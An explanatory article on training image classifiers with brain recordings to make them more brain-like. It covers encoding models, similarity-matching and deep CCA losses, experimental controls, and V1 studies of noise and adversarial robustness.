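# Training neural networks on brain data to make them more brain-like

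## Brain recordings, network representations and what brain-like means

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text, from examples. Since the late 2010s, some researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have also trained networks on recordings from the brains of people, monkeys or mice that saw, heard or read similar material. Others use cheaper data on human cognition, such as where people look on a page or which of three pictures they pick as the odd one out. Both groups want the network's inner workings to resemble a brain's, and hope that this will give the network some of the brain's reliability.

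### How a network represents an input

Neural networks are built from units, which *Neural network models and deep learning* (Kriegeskorte and Golan, 2019) describes for biologists. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel, every later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it, and the last has one unit for each possible answer. A photograph therefore produces a list of numbers in each layer, one per unit, and this list is the layer's representation of the photograph. Here, "representation" means only the pattern of activity that an input produces in a network layer or a brain area.

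The weights start out random. Training adjusts them to lower a loss function, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the desired ones. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the answer to compute how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training then changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the procedure with the next small batch of examples.

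An ordinary classification loss scores a network only on its labels, not on how it arrives at them. Many weight settings fit the training photographs about equally well but classify new ones differently. The network's architecture, learning rule and other design choices help determine which of these settings training reaches. Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, use the term inductive bias for the joint effect of such choices on how a learner generalizes.

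### Accurate on the test, wrong in the field

In most photographs cows stand on grass and camels on sand, so a network can lower its loss by relying on the background. A network that does this will score well on any test set with the same pattern, but it will label a cow on sand "camel". Anthony Zador, in his section of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), calls such mistakes "alien errors", ones that no person or animal would make, and argues that engineers cannot fix them one at a time because there are always more.

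This is a failure to generalize beyond the training distribution, that is, to stay accurate on inputs that differ in kind from the training examples, such as other backgrounds, other lighting, or drawings in place of photographs. The most commonly measured case is corruption robustness, the accuracy a network retains when noise, blur, fog or heavy compression degrades the image. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual test, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to a standard set of test images. It also cites earlier work in which similar corruptions severely lowered the accuracy of networks and affected human perception less. Those networks date from 2021 or earlier, and the size of the gap varies a good deal between networks.

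Adversarial robustness is the accuracy a network retains when somebody slightly alters the input on purpose to cause an error. It is much harder to achieve than robustness to random noise, as an example with a single unit shows. Suppose the unit computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 grey image, with brightness between 0 and 1 and weights of plus or minus 0.1. If every pixel changes by 0.01, up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.06. If each change instead matches the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the sum moves by about 4.1, some 64 times as far, though the picture looks almost the same to a person. An attacker who can compute the loss can find such changes with the same backpropagation that trained the network. A network may therefore withstand random noise well and still fail under deliberate attack.

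Human-like judgment is another property, and accuracy alone does not measure it. Suppose a person and a network each name 90 percent of a set of images correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would still both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of the images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Only agreement above that figure suggests that the same images are hard for both, and a stricter test is whether they also give the same wrong answers. Human-like judgment matters in practice, Zador argues, because a self-driving car with a better overall safety record than human drivers would still be unacceptable if its rare errors included swerving into a yard to hit a child.

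### How researchers record a brain

A network's activations are stored in computer memory, where researchers can read them exactly. Measuring brain activity requires instruments, which differ in how invasive they are and how precisely they locate activity in space and time (Livezey and Glaser, 2020, *Deep learning approaches for neural decoding*).

Electrodes inserted into the brain detect spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which individual neurons signal. They resolve single cells and time spikes to a fraction of a millisecond, but they sample few cells, and because they require surgery, most such data come from animals. Two-photon calcium imaging, which is used only in animals, also resolves single neurons. Experimenters load the cells with a fluorescent indicator that brightens when calcium enters an active neuron, then film them through a laser microscope. This method records more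 neurons than electrodes do, but its timing is less precise because the calcium signal rises and fades more slowly than the spikes behind it. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) gave counts, now old, of about 250 neurons with sub-millisecond timing for electrodes and some 100,000 neurons at intervals of 1.25 seconds for optical microscopy.

Electrocorticography (ECoG) records voltages from a grid of electrodes that surgeons lay on the surface of the human cortex. Each electrode measures the combined activity of many neurons, with a spatial resolution below a centimetre and timing in milliseconds. The volunteers are neurosurgical patients, and surgeons place the electrodes according to the patients' clinical needs, as *A Gaussian Process Model of Human Electrocorticographic Data* notes. Each patient's grid covers only part of the brain.

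Three methods record brain activity without surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltages that the brain's electrical currents produce on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields these currents produce. Both follow activity millisecond by millisecond, but EEG resolves its location only to within centimetres and MEG to within millimetres, according to *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping*. Blinks and muscle tension contaminate both signals. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain in cubes a few millimetres wide, called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds, as *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains, so a scan blurs together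 the words of a spoken sentence. Breathing, heartbeat and head movement also add noise. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* recommends ten or more hours of recording per person to offset the noise in neural data.

All of these can be processed into a table of numbers, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron, electrode or voxel. In the monkey experiment of Safarani and colleagues, each of the 458 columns was a neuron, and each entry was the number of spikes it fired between 40 and 160 milliseconds after an image appeared. A network layer produces a table with the same layout, which makes it possible to use both in one training procedure.

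### From V1 to IT, and the language regions

Visual signals enter the cortex through the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, where neurons respond to edges and bars at particular places and angles. From there, a chain of areas called the ventral stream leads forward through V4 and other areas to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Compared with V1, activity in IT depends much more on which object is present and less on where it is or how large it looks.

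Networks trained only to recognize objects, without any brain data, have a similar order. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) reports that their early layers resemble early visual cortex. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) summarizes earlier work which found that their middle layers best predict V4 and their late layers best predict IT. The same work found that networks predicted the primate brain better as they improved at categorizing objects. Experimenters can use this correspondence to match recordings to layers, applying V1 data to an early layer and IT data to a late one.

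Speech first reaches the auditory cortex, on the upper side of the temporal lobe, which responds to the sound itself. The language regions, which are in the temporal and frontal lobes and on the left side in most people, respond to sentences whether a person hears or reads them. Researchers compare these regions with text and speech models much as they compare IT with vision models.

### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

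Researchers usually make such comparisons with an encoding model, which predicts brain responses from a stimulus. In a common version, they feed a stimulus x to a network, take the activities f(x) of one layer and fit a linear map, so that the predicted response is Wf(x) + b. They keep the network fixed, fit W and b on one set of stimuli, and score the predictions on stimuli not used for fitting. Safarani and colleagues, for example, used 24,000 images for fitting and 75 for testing.

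No model can score perfectly, because a neuron does not respond in the same way each time the same image appears. The noise ceiling is the best score that the reliability of the recording allows. Suppose a neuron's response has variance S across different images and variance N across repeated showings of the same image. After averaging over n showings, a perfect model could explain at most S / (S + N/n) of the variance. With N four times S, that is 20 percent for single showings and 91 percent for averages over 40. A model that explains 15 percent of the single-showing variance therefore explains three quarters of the variance that any model could. This is a good reason to repeat the test images, as Safarani and colleagues did 40 to 50 times per session. Because the ceiling depends on the reliability of the recording, raw scores from fMRI and from electrodes are not directly comparable.

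### Three meanings of brain-like

Papers in this field call a network brain-like on three grounds. Its activations may predict brain activity through an encoding model. It may have the same similarity structure as the brain, so that inputs that produce similar patterns in the brain also do so in the network. Or it may behave like a person, including by making similar errors.

Pictures of a mouse, a cow, a cup and a car are enough to show how these differ. Suppose a hypothetical brain area has two neurons. One fires at 10 for animals and 0 for objects, and the other fires at 1 for large things and 0 for small ones. The area's response to the mouse is then close to its response to the cow (a distance of 1) and far from its response to the cup (a distance of 10).

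A network layer could have two units, one that is 1 for animals and 0 otherwise, and one that is 10 for large things and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the first unit by 10 and dividing the second by 10 reproduces the brain responses exactly, so the encoding score is perfect. Yet in the network's representation, the mouse is close to the cup and far from the cow. The score also doesn't determine the network's behaviour, which depends on the later layers. If those swap the labels, the network will call every animal an object.

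A lookup table that stores the name a person gave to each of the four pictures matches the person's answers but not the brain's similarity structure. It has one unit per picture, so every pair of pictures is equally far apart, and it cannot predict the brain's response to a fifth picture. A network can also have brain-like similarity structure without brain-like behaviour, since a layer that copied the two neurons exactly could still feed the mislabelled output. It is harder to have brain-like similarity structure without being able to predict the brain's responses. If every distance matches exactly, the network's activities are a rotated, mirrored or shifted copy of the brain's, and a linear map will recover the brain's activities from them. Researchers usually test for a looser match, such as a correlation between the two sets of distances, which makes accurate prediction less certain.

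Measures of similarity can disagree in real networks too. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that object recognition models with better performance often agree less well with human judgments. It also cites a study in which most unmodified vision models matched human similarity judgments poorly, but a learned linear transformation removed much of the mismatch. This is a larger-scale version of the rescaling in the two-unit example. A claim that training made a network "more brain-like" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure improved.

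### Representational alignment and value alignment

Muttenthaler and colleagues define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. In practice, this means how closely the systems agree on which inputs are similar and which are different. Value alignment is a different property, an AI system's pursuit of what people want and consider right. Systems can have the first without the second. For example, a burglar and a householder may agree perfectly about which items in a house are alike and which are valuable, but want opposite things done with them.

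Human-like concepts and value alignment may still be connected. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so a system without those concepts will misread their values. Even if they are right, shared concepts would be necessary but not sufficient for value alignment.

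### The hypothesis under test

Sinz and colleagues gave an early statement of the idea behind the experiments. They argued that artificial networks have rather nonspecific inductive biases and often rely on patterns peculiar to their training data, whereas brains cope with comparatively drastic changes in sensory input all the time. In their view, neuroscience could supply better biases by constraining the representations and architecture of networks. Later authors credit the same paper with the neural co-training hypothesis. It holds that if a network learns to predict neural responses while training on its ordinary task, and the two tasks share layers, predicting the responses will make the representations in those layers more robust. Safarani and colleagues add a reason to use responses instead of copying the brain's wiring: nobody yet knows the wiring in enough detail to copy what makes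 it generalize.

The hypothesis depends on three claims: that brains generalize well, that brain recordings contain some of the reason, and that training can transfer it to a network. The first has the most support, at least for vision. The second is much less certain. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* raises the possibility that people recognize objects robustly because of intuitive physics and implicit knowledge of cause and effect. If so, recordings from a few hundred neurons that respond to edges may contain little of what matters. Jain and colleagues have a related worry about V1, whose responses change with the slightest change in the image, so they add data from V4 and IT. The third claim can be tested, but the results are easy to misjudge, since a network may improve merely because any additional training target, even a meaningless one, keeps it from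 overfitting.

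## How recordings enter training and which controls the experiments need

Most experiments that train a network on brain data add one term to its loss function:

total loss = task loss + α × brain loss

The task loss is the ordinary one, for instance for naming objects. The brain loss grows as the network's representation departs from the recorded brain activity, and the number α sets how much that departure costs. This is neural regularization. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used it with recordings from mice. At each training step they passed a batch of labelled photographs through the network to compute the task loss, then a batch of images that the mice had seen to compute the brain loss. Backpropagation gives every weight a gradient from each loss, and the weight follows the sum of the two, with the second multiplied by α. (Some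 experiments on language models reverse the sign of the brain gradient, so that training removes brain-related information.)

The two batches can come from different collections, and the images the animals saw need no labels, so old recordings can be used for new tasks. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, along with public V1 recordings of monkeys viewing 270 natural images.

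When α is zero, the network trains as usual. As α rises, task performance suffers more wherever the two losses push a network weight in opposite directions. Li and colleagues tried values from 0 to 32 and found that accuracy on noisy images kept rising. Federer and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images. They kept adjusting the coefficient on the brain loss to hold that term at a fixed fraction of the task loss. Accuracy peaked at a fraction of one tenth and fell at larger ones. Applying the brain loss during only the first 10 of 100 passes through the training set gave a similar benefit to applying it throughout.

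No single weight for the brain loss suits every network. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer*, Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) weighted the brain loss by λ and the task loss by 1 − λ. A small network did best with λ at 0.5. In ResNet-50, a much deeper network, 0.1 helped slightly, but 0.25 and 0.5 left it less accurate than training with no brain loss.

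### Matching similarity matrices

A network layer may have thousands of units and a recording only a few hundred neurons, so there is no direct way to subtract one set of responses from the other. One solution is to compare similarity matrices, which have a row and a column for every image. Each entry measures how similar the responses to two images are, so the matrix is the same size for any system shown the same images.

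Li and colleagues measured similarity with a centered cosine. If f_i is the list of activities that image i produces in a layer, and f̄ is the average list over all images, the similarity of images i and j is

S_ij = (f_i − f̄) · (f_j − f̄) / (‖f_i − f̄‖ ‖f_j − f̄‖)

The dot in the numerator means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, the square root of its sum of squares. The result is 1 when two images move the activity away from its average in the same direction, and −1 when they move it in opposite directions. They computed the brain's similarities in the same way, after scaling each neuron by its signal-to-noise ratio so that unreliable neurons counted for little. The loss for one pair is

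L_similarity = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

The function arctanh(s) = ½ ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)) stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so a mismatch between 0.90 and 0.95 adds about 50 times as much to the loss as one between 0.10 and 0.15.

Take three images from a large set, showing a wolf, a dog and a kettle, with these invented similarities:

| Pair | S_brain | S_network | Loss | Effect of a training step |
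|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and dog | 0.6 | 0.2 | (0.203 − 0.693)² ≈ 0.24 | More similar |
| Wolf and kettle | 0.1 | 0.5 | (0.549 − 0.100)² ≈ 0.20 | Less similar |
| Dog and kettle | −0.2 | −0.3 | (−0.310 + 0.203)² ≈ 0.01 | Slightly more similar |

The slope of the loss with respect to S_network is 2[arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)] / (1 − S_network²), which is −1.02 for wolf and dog, 1.20 for wolf and kettle, and −0.23 for dog and kettle. Training moves each similarity against its slope, so it turns the wolf's list of activities towards the dog's and away from the kettle's, and barely changes the angle between the dog's and the kettle's. The cosine depends only on the directions of these lists as vectors, not on their magnitudes.

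The experimenters must also choose which layer of the network to match to the brain data. Li and colleagues averaged the similarities from five layers, using trainable weights that summed to one. Nearly all the weight usually ended up on a single layer, most often an early one. Federer and colleagues chose the layer by hand, and found that matching V1 data in a later layer made the network worse than one trained without brain data.

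Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two matrices as wholes. For each system, subtract the average from every column of the response table, then take the dot product of every pair of rows. If K is the resulting matrix for the network and M the one for the brain,

CKA = Σ K_ij M_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ M_ij²)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 when the network's and the brain's dot-product matrices are proportional, so the brain loss can be 1 − CKA. Unlike cosine similarities, dot products depend on the size of the responses, so images that evoke strong responses count for more. Li and colleagues note that their loss is close to CKA when the similarities are not near 1 or −1.

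CKA depends mostly on the neurons whose responses vary most, as the earlier example of the mouse, cow, cup and car shows. In that example, one neuron in the brain area fired at 10 for animals and another fired at 1 for large things. A layer with those two scales swapped has a CKA of only 0.02 with the brain area. The size neuron varies so little that it barely affects the score, so a layer with only the animal unit scores 0.99995, although it cannot distinguish a mouse from a cow.

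Real data show the same weakness. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* maximizes similarity scores directly and reports that high scores, especially on CKA, did not guarantee that task-relevant information was encoded as in the neural data. Yet when *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures on vision models, linear CKA was among the best at distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones. These findings are compatible because a score can distinguish networks that weren't optimized for it, even if training on it can raise it without making a network more brain-like. A higher CKA after training on CKA is therefore weak evidence that the network has become more brain-like, and a different measure or behaviour is a better test.

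### Predicting responses through a readout

Co-training attaches an encoding model to the network while it learns. In the experiment of Safarani and colleagues, a middle layer of an image classifier sent its output both to the later layers, which named the object, and to a readout, which predicted the spike count of each V1 neuron. The neural loss was the mean squared error of those predictions. In place of a fixed α, they used two trainable numbers, σc for classification and σn for the neural task:

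L = L_class/σc² + L_neural/(2σn²) + log σc + log σn

A large σ reduces the influence of its task, and the logarithms keep both σ values from growing without limit. For given losses, setting the slopes to zero shows that the total is lowest at σc² = 2L_class and σn² = L_neural. With a classification loss of 2 and a neural loss of 0.5, σc² would settle at 4 and σn² at 0.5, so each weighted loss would equal one half. The weights therefore adjust as the losses change, and a 10 percent reduction in either loss lowers the total by about the same amount. The experimenters still had to choose how many batches of each kind to use, and they trained models at 12 different ratios.

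Li and colleagues considered a readout but decided against it, because a linear readout can undo many changes in how the layer below scales or mixes its signals. A linear readout from the layer with swapped scales would predict both neurons perfectly, so training would not change the layer, whereas similarity matching would correct it.

That makes the readout the weaker constraint, but a strict match also has a drawback when the recorded neurons are a small and arbitrary sample of an area. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) may offer a middle way by comparing models with brains through the kinds of transform that relate one animal's responses to another's. These transforms predicted neural activity accurately while distinguishing between brain areas. The paper is about comparing models, but a readout restricted in the same way might also provide a tighter training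 signal.

### Canonical correlation and contrastive losses

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weights a and b that make the weighted sums a·x and b·y correlate as strongly as possible across images, where x is the network's activities and y is the brain's. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. For the layer with swapped scales, both correlations are 1, so CCA, like a readout, does not detect the change in scales.

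Pirlot and colleagues used a nonlinear version, deep CCA, because they saw three faults in the matrix matching of Federer and colleagues. The matching makes an entire layer resemble around a hundred neurons that respond to only part of the visual field, it cannot handle strongly nonlinear relations, and it weights noisy neurons as heavily as reliable ones. Li and colleagues' version addresses the last fault by scaling by signal-to-noise ratio. In deep CCA, the layer's activities and the brain's responses each pass through a separate small network with three layers of 1,024 units and 10 outputs. The loss is minus the average correlation between the two sets of outputs.

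Each of the small networks has more than two million weights, but the recordings covered only 956 images. The networks are flexible enough that they could learn to produce correlated outputs for those images largely on their own, with little change to the layer they are meant to shape.

Jain and colleagues kept the small networks but also tried two losses from self-supervised learning, in which networks learn without labels. InfoNCE rewards the network when the output for an image is closer to the output for the brain response to that image than to the outputs for other responses in the batch. VICReg pulls the matching outputs together and adds two penalties, one that keeps each output number varying across images and one that stops different numbers from duplicating one another. These penalties would help somewhat even if the brain responses carried no information, which matters for the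 controls below.

### Fine-tuning to predict voxels

Some experiments drop the task loss. The simplest form of brain-tuning takes a pretrained network, replaces its output layer with a linear map to fMRI voxels, and continues training to reduce the squared error of the predicted responses. Because the fMRI signal is slow, the map usually combines the network's activity over the several seconds before each scan.

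Without a task loss, nothing in the objective preserves the network's earlier abilities. Researchers can train briefly or limit which weights can change, then measure performance on the old tasks.

### Which weights may change

If all weights can change, the network can adapt most, but it can also fit the noise in a small recording or lose skills it learned earlier. In co-training, the brain loss directly changes only the readout and the layers below it. It affects the later layers indirectly, because their input changes while they learn to classify.

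Safarani and colleagues measured how much robustness the lower layers alone could provide. They trained a network on distorted images, froze it up to the shared layer, and retrained the later layers from scratch on clean images only. The robustness of this network, which they called the Oracle, is roughly what one can expect from perfect lower layers. A co-trained network that is less robust than one trained entirely on distorted images may therefore have reached that limit.

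Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the change in another way. It freezes a trained weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the rank is 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. B normally starts at zero, so the network at first behaves exactly as before, and removing BA restores the original. Having fewer adjustable numbers reduces the network's capacity to memorize a recording. However, it also makes a failure harder to interpret, because a brain-like representation may need a larger change than BA permits.

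### What each control rules out

The first control is an untreated network, with α set to zero. Two training runs differ by chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Jain and colleagues therefore trained treated and untreated networks with the same ten random seeds, so that each pair had identical starting weights and the same order of task images. They then tested the differences within pairs. They also corrected for testing 19 kinds of corruption, of which about one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Several apparent gains from deep CCA disappeared after the correction.

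The brain-trained network has also had more training. Li and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of labelled images and images from the mouse experiment, which roughly doubled the training time. In Jain and colleagues' setup, one pass through the data took 14 seconds for the baseline and 77 seconds with brain losses at three stages. In a fair comparison, the control gets the same extra images and the same number of weight updates. A fine-tuning experiment therefore needs, besides the original model, a copy tuned for equally long on the same stories or pictures with an ordinary objective. The search for good settings should also be equally thorough for the control and the brain-trained network. Pirlot and colleagues picked the best λ separately for real and shuffled data, and Federer and colleagues repeated their random controls at other brain-loss weights.

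In a shuffled control, the network sees the same images for the same number of steps, with the same loss, but the brain responses are matched to the wrong images. If training on the real responses works better, their content must matter. The responses can be shuffled in two ways. Moving each whole response pattern to another image preserves the correlations between neurons and breaks only the link to the images. Federer and colleagues instead shuffled each neuron's responses separately, which preserves that neuron's range of firing rates but also destroys the correlations. A network that beats only the second kind of control may have benefited from those correlations rather than from anything the brain encodes about particular images.

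Random targets preserve even less. Federer and colleagues drew random numbers with the same mean and variance as the V1 data (0.495 and 0.582²), and in a further control raised the mean to 5. Accuracy was worse with the second set, which they took as a sign that V1-like statistics help. But the difference may come from their similarity measure, a cosine computed without subtracting the mean. For independent random responses, its expected value is about mean² / (mean² + variance), which is 0.42 for the first set and 0.99 for the second. The second set therefore trained the layer to represent all images almost identically, so the first set's higher accuracy is weak evidence for the benefit of V1-like statistics.

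One control uses another neural network as the teacher, so the target contains information about the images. This tests whether any good visual representation would work as well as a brain's. Li and colleagues used a layer from VGG-19, an image classifier that earlier work had found to resemble V1. The control is demanding because VGG-19 had been trained on far more labelled photographs than the student. In their experiment, VGG-19 and shuffled targets both made the student somewhat more robust to noise, but less than the mouse data did.

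Safarani and colleagues added a teacher as a positive control. They trained a network to reproduce their robust Oracle's responses to clean images, and it became nearly as robust as the Oracle without seeing distorted images in training. So the method can transfer robustness when the teacher has it. Without this control, a null result with brain data could reflect either a poor teacher or a poor method.

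### Why a shuffled target still regularizes

When a network cannot predict a target, it minimizes squared error by outputting the target's average. If the three brain similarities in the wolf example were repeatedly reassigned at random, the best answer for every pair would be their average on the arctanh scale, 0.197, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.19. A real control uses one fixed shuffle, but the effect is similar because 5,000 images form about 12.5 million pairs, which are hard to memorize. The loss therefore pulls all pairs towards one moderate similarity. This still discourages the layer from giving many images nearly the same representation, and it limits how closely the weights can fit the training labels.

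Federer and colleagues saw signs of this. As they increased the weight of the V1 data, activity in the matched layer varied more from image to image, and they suggest that the target teaches the network a useful distribution of activity. This cannot be the full explanation, because the variation kept growing after accuracy had begun to fall. But both they and Pirlot and colleagues found that shuffled V1 data gave almost the same accuracy as real data.

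When a network predicts shuffled responses through a readout, the best prediction for each neuron is its average response. The readout can produce this from a constant without using the image, so the training signal to the shared layers fades. This may help explain why Safarani and colleagues found no benefit from shuffled responses. The result of a shuffled control therefore applies only to the loss it was run with. Jain and colleagues found that shuffling lowered robustness sharply under deep CCA and mildly under VICReg, and made no difference under InfoNCE.

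A gain over an untreated baseline proves little about the brain, and a gain over the shuffled control is not sufficient either. The network trained with real data has to beat both on the property in question. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, deep CCA at all three stages did far better than its shuffled version but did not significantly improve on the untreated network for any corruption. The gap arose because the shuffled data had made the network worse. Results can also differ between properties. In Pirlot and colleagues' experiment, the networks trained with real and shuffled data came within 0.4 percentage points of each other on accuracy, but the one trained with real data withstood adversarial attacks better.

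## Training experiments with recordings from early visual cortex

Between 2019 and 2022, four teams published experiments in which they trained image classifiers on V1 recordings. The experiments are small by current standards. The classifiers sorted photographs no more than 64 pixels wide, the monkey recordings covered fewer than 500 neurons, and the largest network, ResNet-50, dates from 2015. The teams also overlap. Fabian Sinz and Andreas Tolias worked on both the mouse experiment of Li and colleagues and the monkey experiment of Safarani and colleagues. Joel Zylberberg and Alona Fyshe worked on the other two, by Federer and colleagues and by Pirlot and colleagues, which shared a set of monkey recordings.

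### Mouse recordings and noisy images

Li and colleagues chose mice because genetic tools make it possible to record about 8,000 neurons at once. The mice were awake, with their heads fixed, and could run on a treadmill while 5,100 grey photographs appeared for half a second each. They saw 5,000 of the photographs once and the other 100 ten times, so the researchers could measure how much responses to the same image vary.

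Neural responses to the same photograph vary a lot between showings. For the repeated photographs, similarities computed from single showings correlated at only 0.39 with similarities averaged over the repeats. The researchers therefore fitted an encoding model, a small three-layer network that predicted each neuron's response from the image, the position and size of the pupil, and the running speed. Similarities computed from its predictions correlated at 0.73 with the averages. The predicted responses, averaged over eight recording sessions, became the target for neural regularization. The researchers applied this regularization to ResNet18, an 18-layer network, as it learned to classify grey versions of the small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes.

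The researchers then added random noise to the test images. At the highest noise level, the ordinary network classified about 20 percent of them correctly and the brain-regularized one about 50 percent, averaged over five training runs each. The brain-regularized network was slightly less accurate on clean images. A deeper network trained on 100 classes showed the same pattern. A network trained with similarities taken directly from the raw recordings also did better than the ordinary one on visibly noisy images, but by a smaller margin.

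Li and colleagues trained the student on responses predicted by an artificial network, which they had fitted to mouse data and regularized heavily. Heavy regularization favours smooth and simple responses, so some of the student's robustness might come from that smoothness rather than from the mouse data. Neither the shuffled control nor the VGG-19 control rules this out. A better test would use a predictor of the same design fitted to something other than brain responses.

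The team also attacked the networks by searching for the smallest change to each of 1,000 test images that would alter a network's answer. They measured the size of a change both by the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and by the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The medians were as follows.

| Training target | Largest change to a pixel | Root of summed squares |
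|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 layer | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled responses | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Predicted mouse responses | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Shuffled responses thus produced about half of the gain. The whole gain was also small. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, an attacker had to change pixels by 0.87 of a level instead of 0.64. A network trained on attacked images, a procedure called adversarial training, withstood changes of about 7.4 levels. Li and colleagues reply that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, while their method does not target any particular attack. They later ran a wider range of attacks, but the text and a figure caption in their supplement are inconsistent about which measures improved. They did not test attacks on the network trained on raw recordings.

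### Macaque recordings and clean accuracy

Federer and colleagues tested whether training on V1 data would make a classifier more accurate on ordinary images. They used public recordings of 392 neurons in three anaesthetized macaques, recorded about 39 at a time, with each image shown for a tenth of a second. They trained CORnet-Z, a small network with four stages named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and applied the brain loss to the V1 stage.

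Training with V1 data raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 46.5 to 49.7 percent over ten random initializations. The researchers then switched from plain gradient descent to Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. With Adam, the network reached 49.2 percent without V1 data and 50.1 percent with it. Switching algorithms therefore added 2.7 points without V1 data, and the benefit of V1 data shrank from 3.2 points to 0.9. With a different nonlinear function in the units, accuracy averaged 41.8 percent without V1 data and 47 percent with it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

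They also looked at the kinds of mistakes the networks made. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 larger categories, so calling a mouse a hamster counts as a milder error than calling it a skyscraper. With V1 data, the share of errors that stayed within the right category rose from 22.8 to 23.9 percent. The researchers also mislabelled 10 to 50 percent of the training images, and the networks with V1 data remained more accurate on correctly labelled test images. Neither benefit required real responses. Shuffled data also gave 23.9 percent, and random numbers with the mean and variance of the V1 data also protected against wrong labels.

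Pirlot and colleagues achieved larger gains from the same recordings with deep CCA. They included the animals' responses to striped gratings, averaged responses over 20 showings of each image, and kept the 80 strongest components of each session's activity. CORnet-Z's accuracy rose from 47.4 to 52.3 percent over five runs, and the share of images it placed in the right broader category rose from 59 to 64.5 percent. On ResNet-50, however, the best setting reached 68.61 percent, compared with 68.14 percent without brain data, with only three runs per setting. They had suspected beforehand that such a strong network would already form sophisticated, brain-like representations by itself.

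An adversarial test gave evidence that the real responses mattered. The attacks used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, each in the direction that increases the network's error, as in the earlier example with one unit. Training on real V1 responses protected the network against moderate attacks better than training on shuffled responses did. Under stronger attacks, the network trained on shuffled responses did worse than the ordinary network.

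A single-step attack is weak because it gives only a loose upper bound on the smallest harmful change, as Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. A network can therefore look robust because the attack missed smaller harmful changes. The advantage of real over shuffled responses might remain under a thorough search, as it did with the mouse data, but this test cannot show that it would.

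### Macaque recordings and corrupted images

Safarani and colleagues collected new data, recording 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques over 32 sessions. The animals kept their gaze on a small spot while photographs appeared for 120 milliseconds each. The researchers too first trained an encoding model, then used it to predict responses to greyscale versions of the 100,000 training images in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They co-trained a version of VGG-19 on these images and the predicted responses, without any corrupted images.

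The test used 14 kinds of image corruption, each at five strengths. The robustness score is a network's accuracy on each corruption divided by the ordinary network's accuracy, averaged across corruptions, so the ordinary network scores 100 percent. Co-training on predicted responses gave a score of 118 percent, while shuffled responses gave 98 percent. With predicted responses, accuracy improved on 9 of the 14 corruptions, all of them kinds of noise, blur or digital distortion. There was no gain on weather effects.

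Co-training directly on the recorded responses gave 109 percent, about half the gain from predicted ones. Safarani and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Predictions contain no trial-to-trial noise, and they were available for all 100,000 classification images, whereas the monkeys had seen 24,000 different images. The comparison changed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. As in the mouse experiment, training worked better with responses predicted by an encoding model than with the recordings themselves.

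The researchers also trained 60 networks with varying balances between the two tasks. Networks that predicted V1 better tended to be more robust, even after the researchers corrected for clean accuracy. The relationship was about 200 times weaker with shuffled responses.

Although robustness improved, accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3 to 46.3 percent. The Oracle experiments suggest that co-training does not have to reduce clean accuracy. A network co-trained on the responses of the Oracle, whose lower layers had learned from distorted images, scored 49.6 percent on clean images, as good as the baseline. The loss with monkey data must therefore be related to the V1 responses themselves or to the encoding model used in their place.

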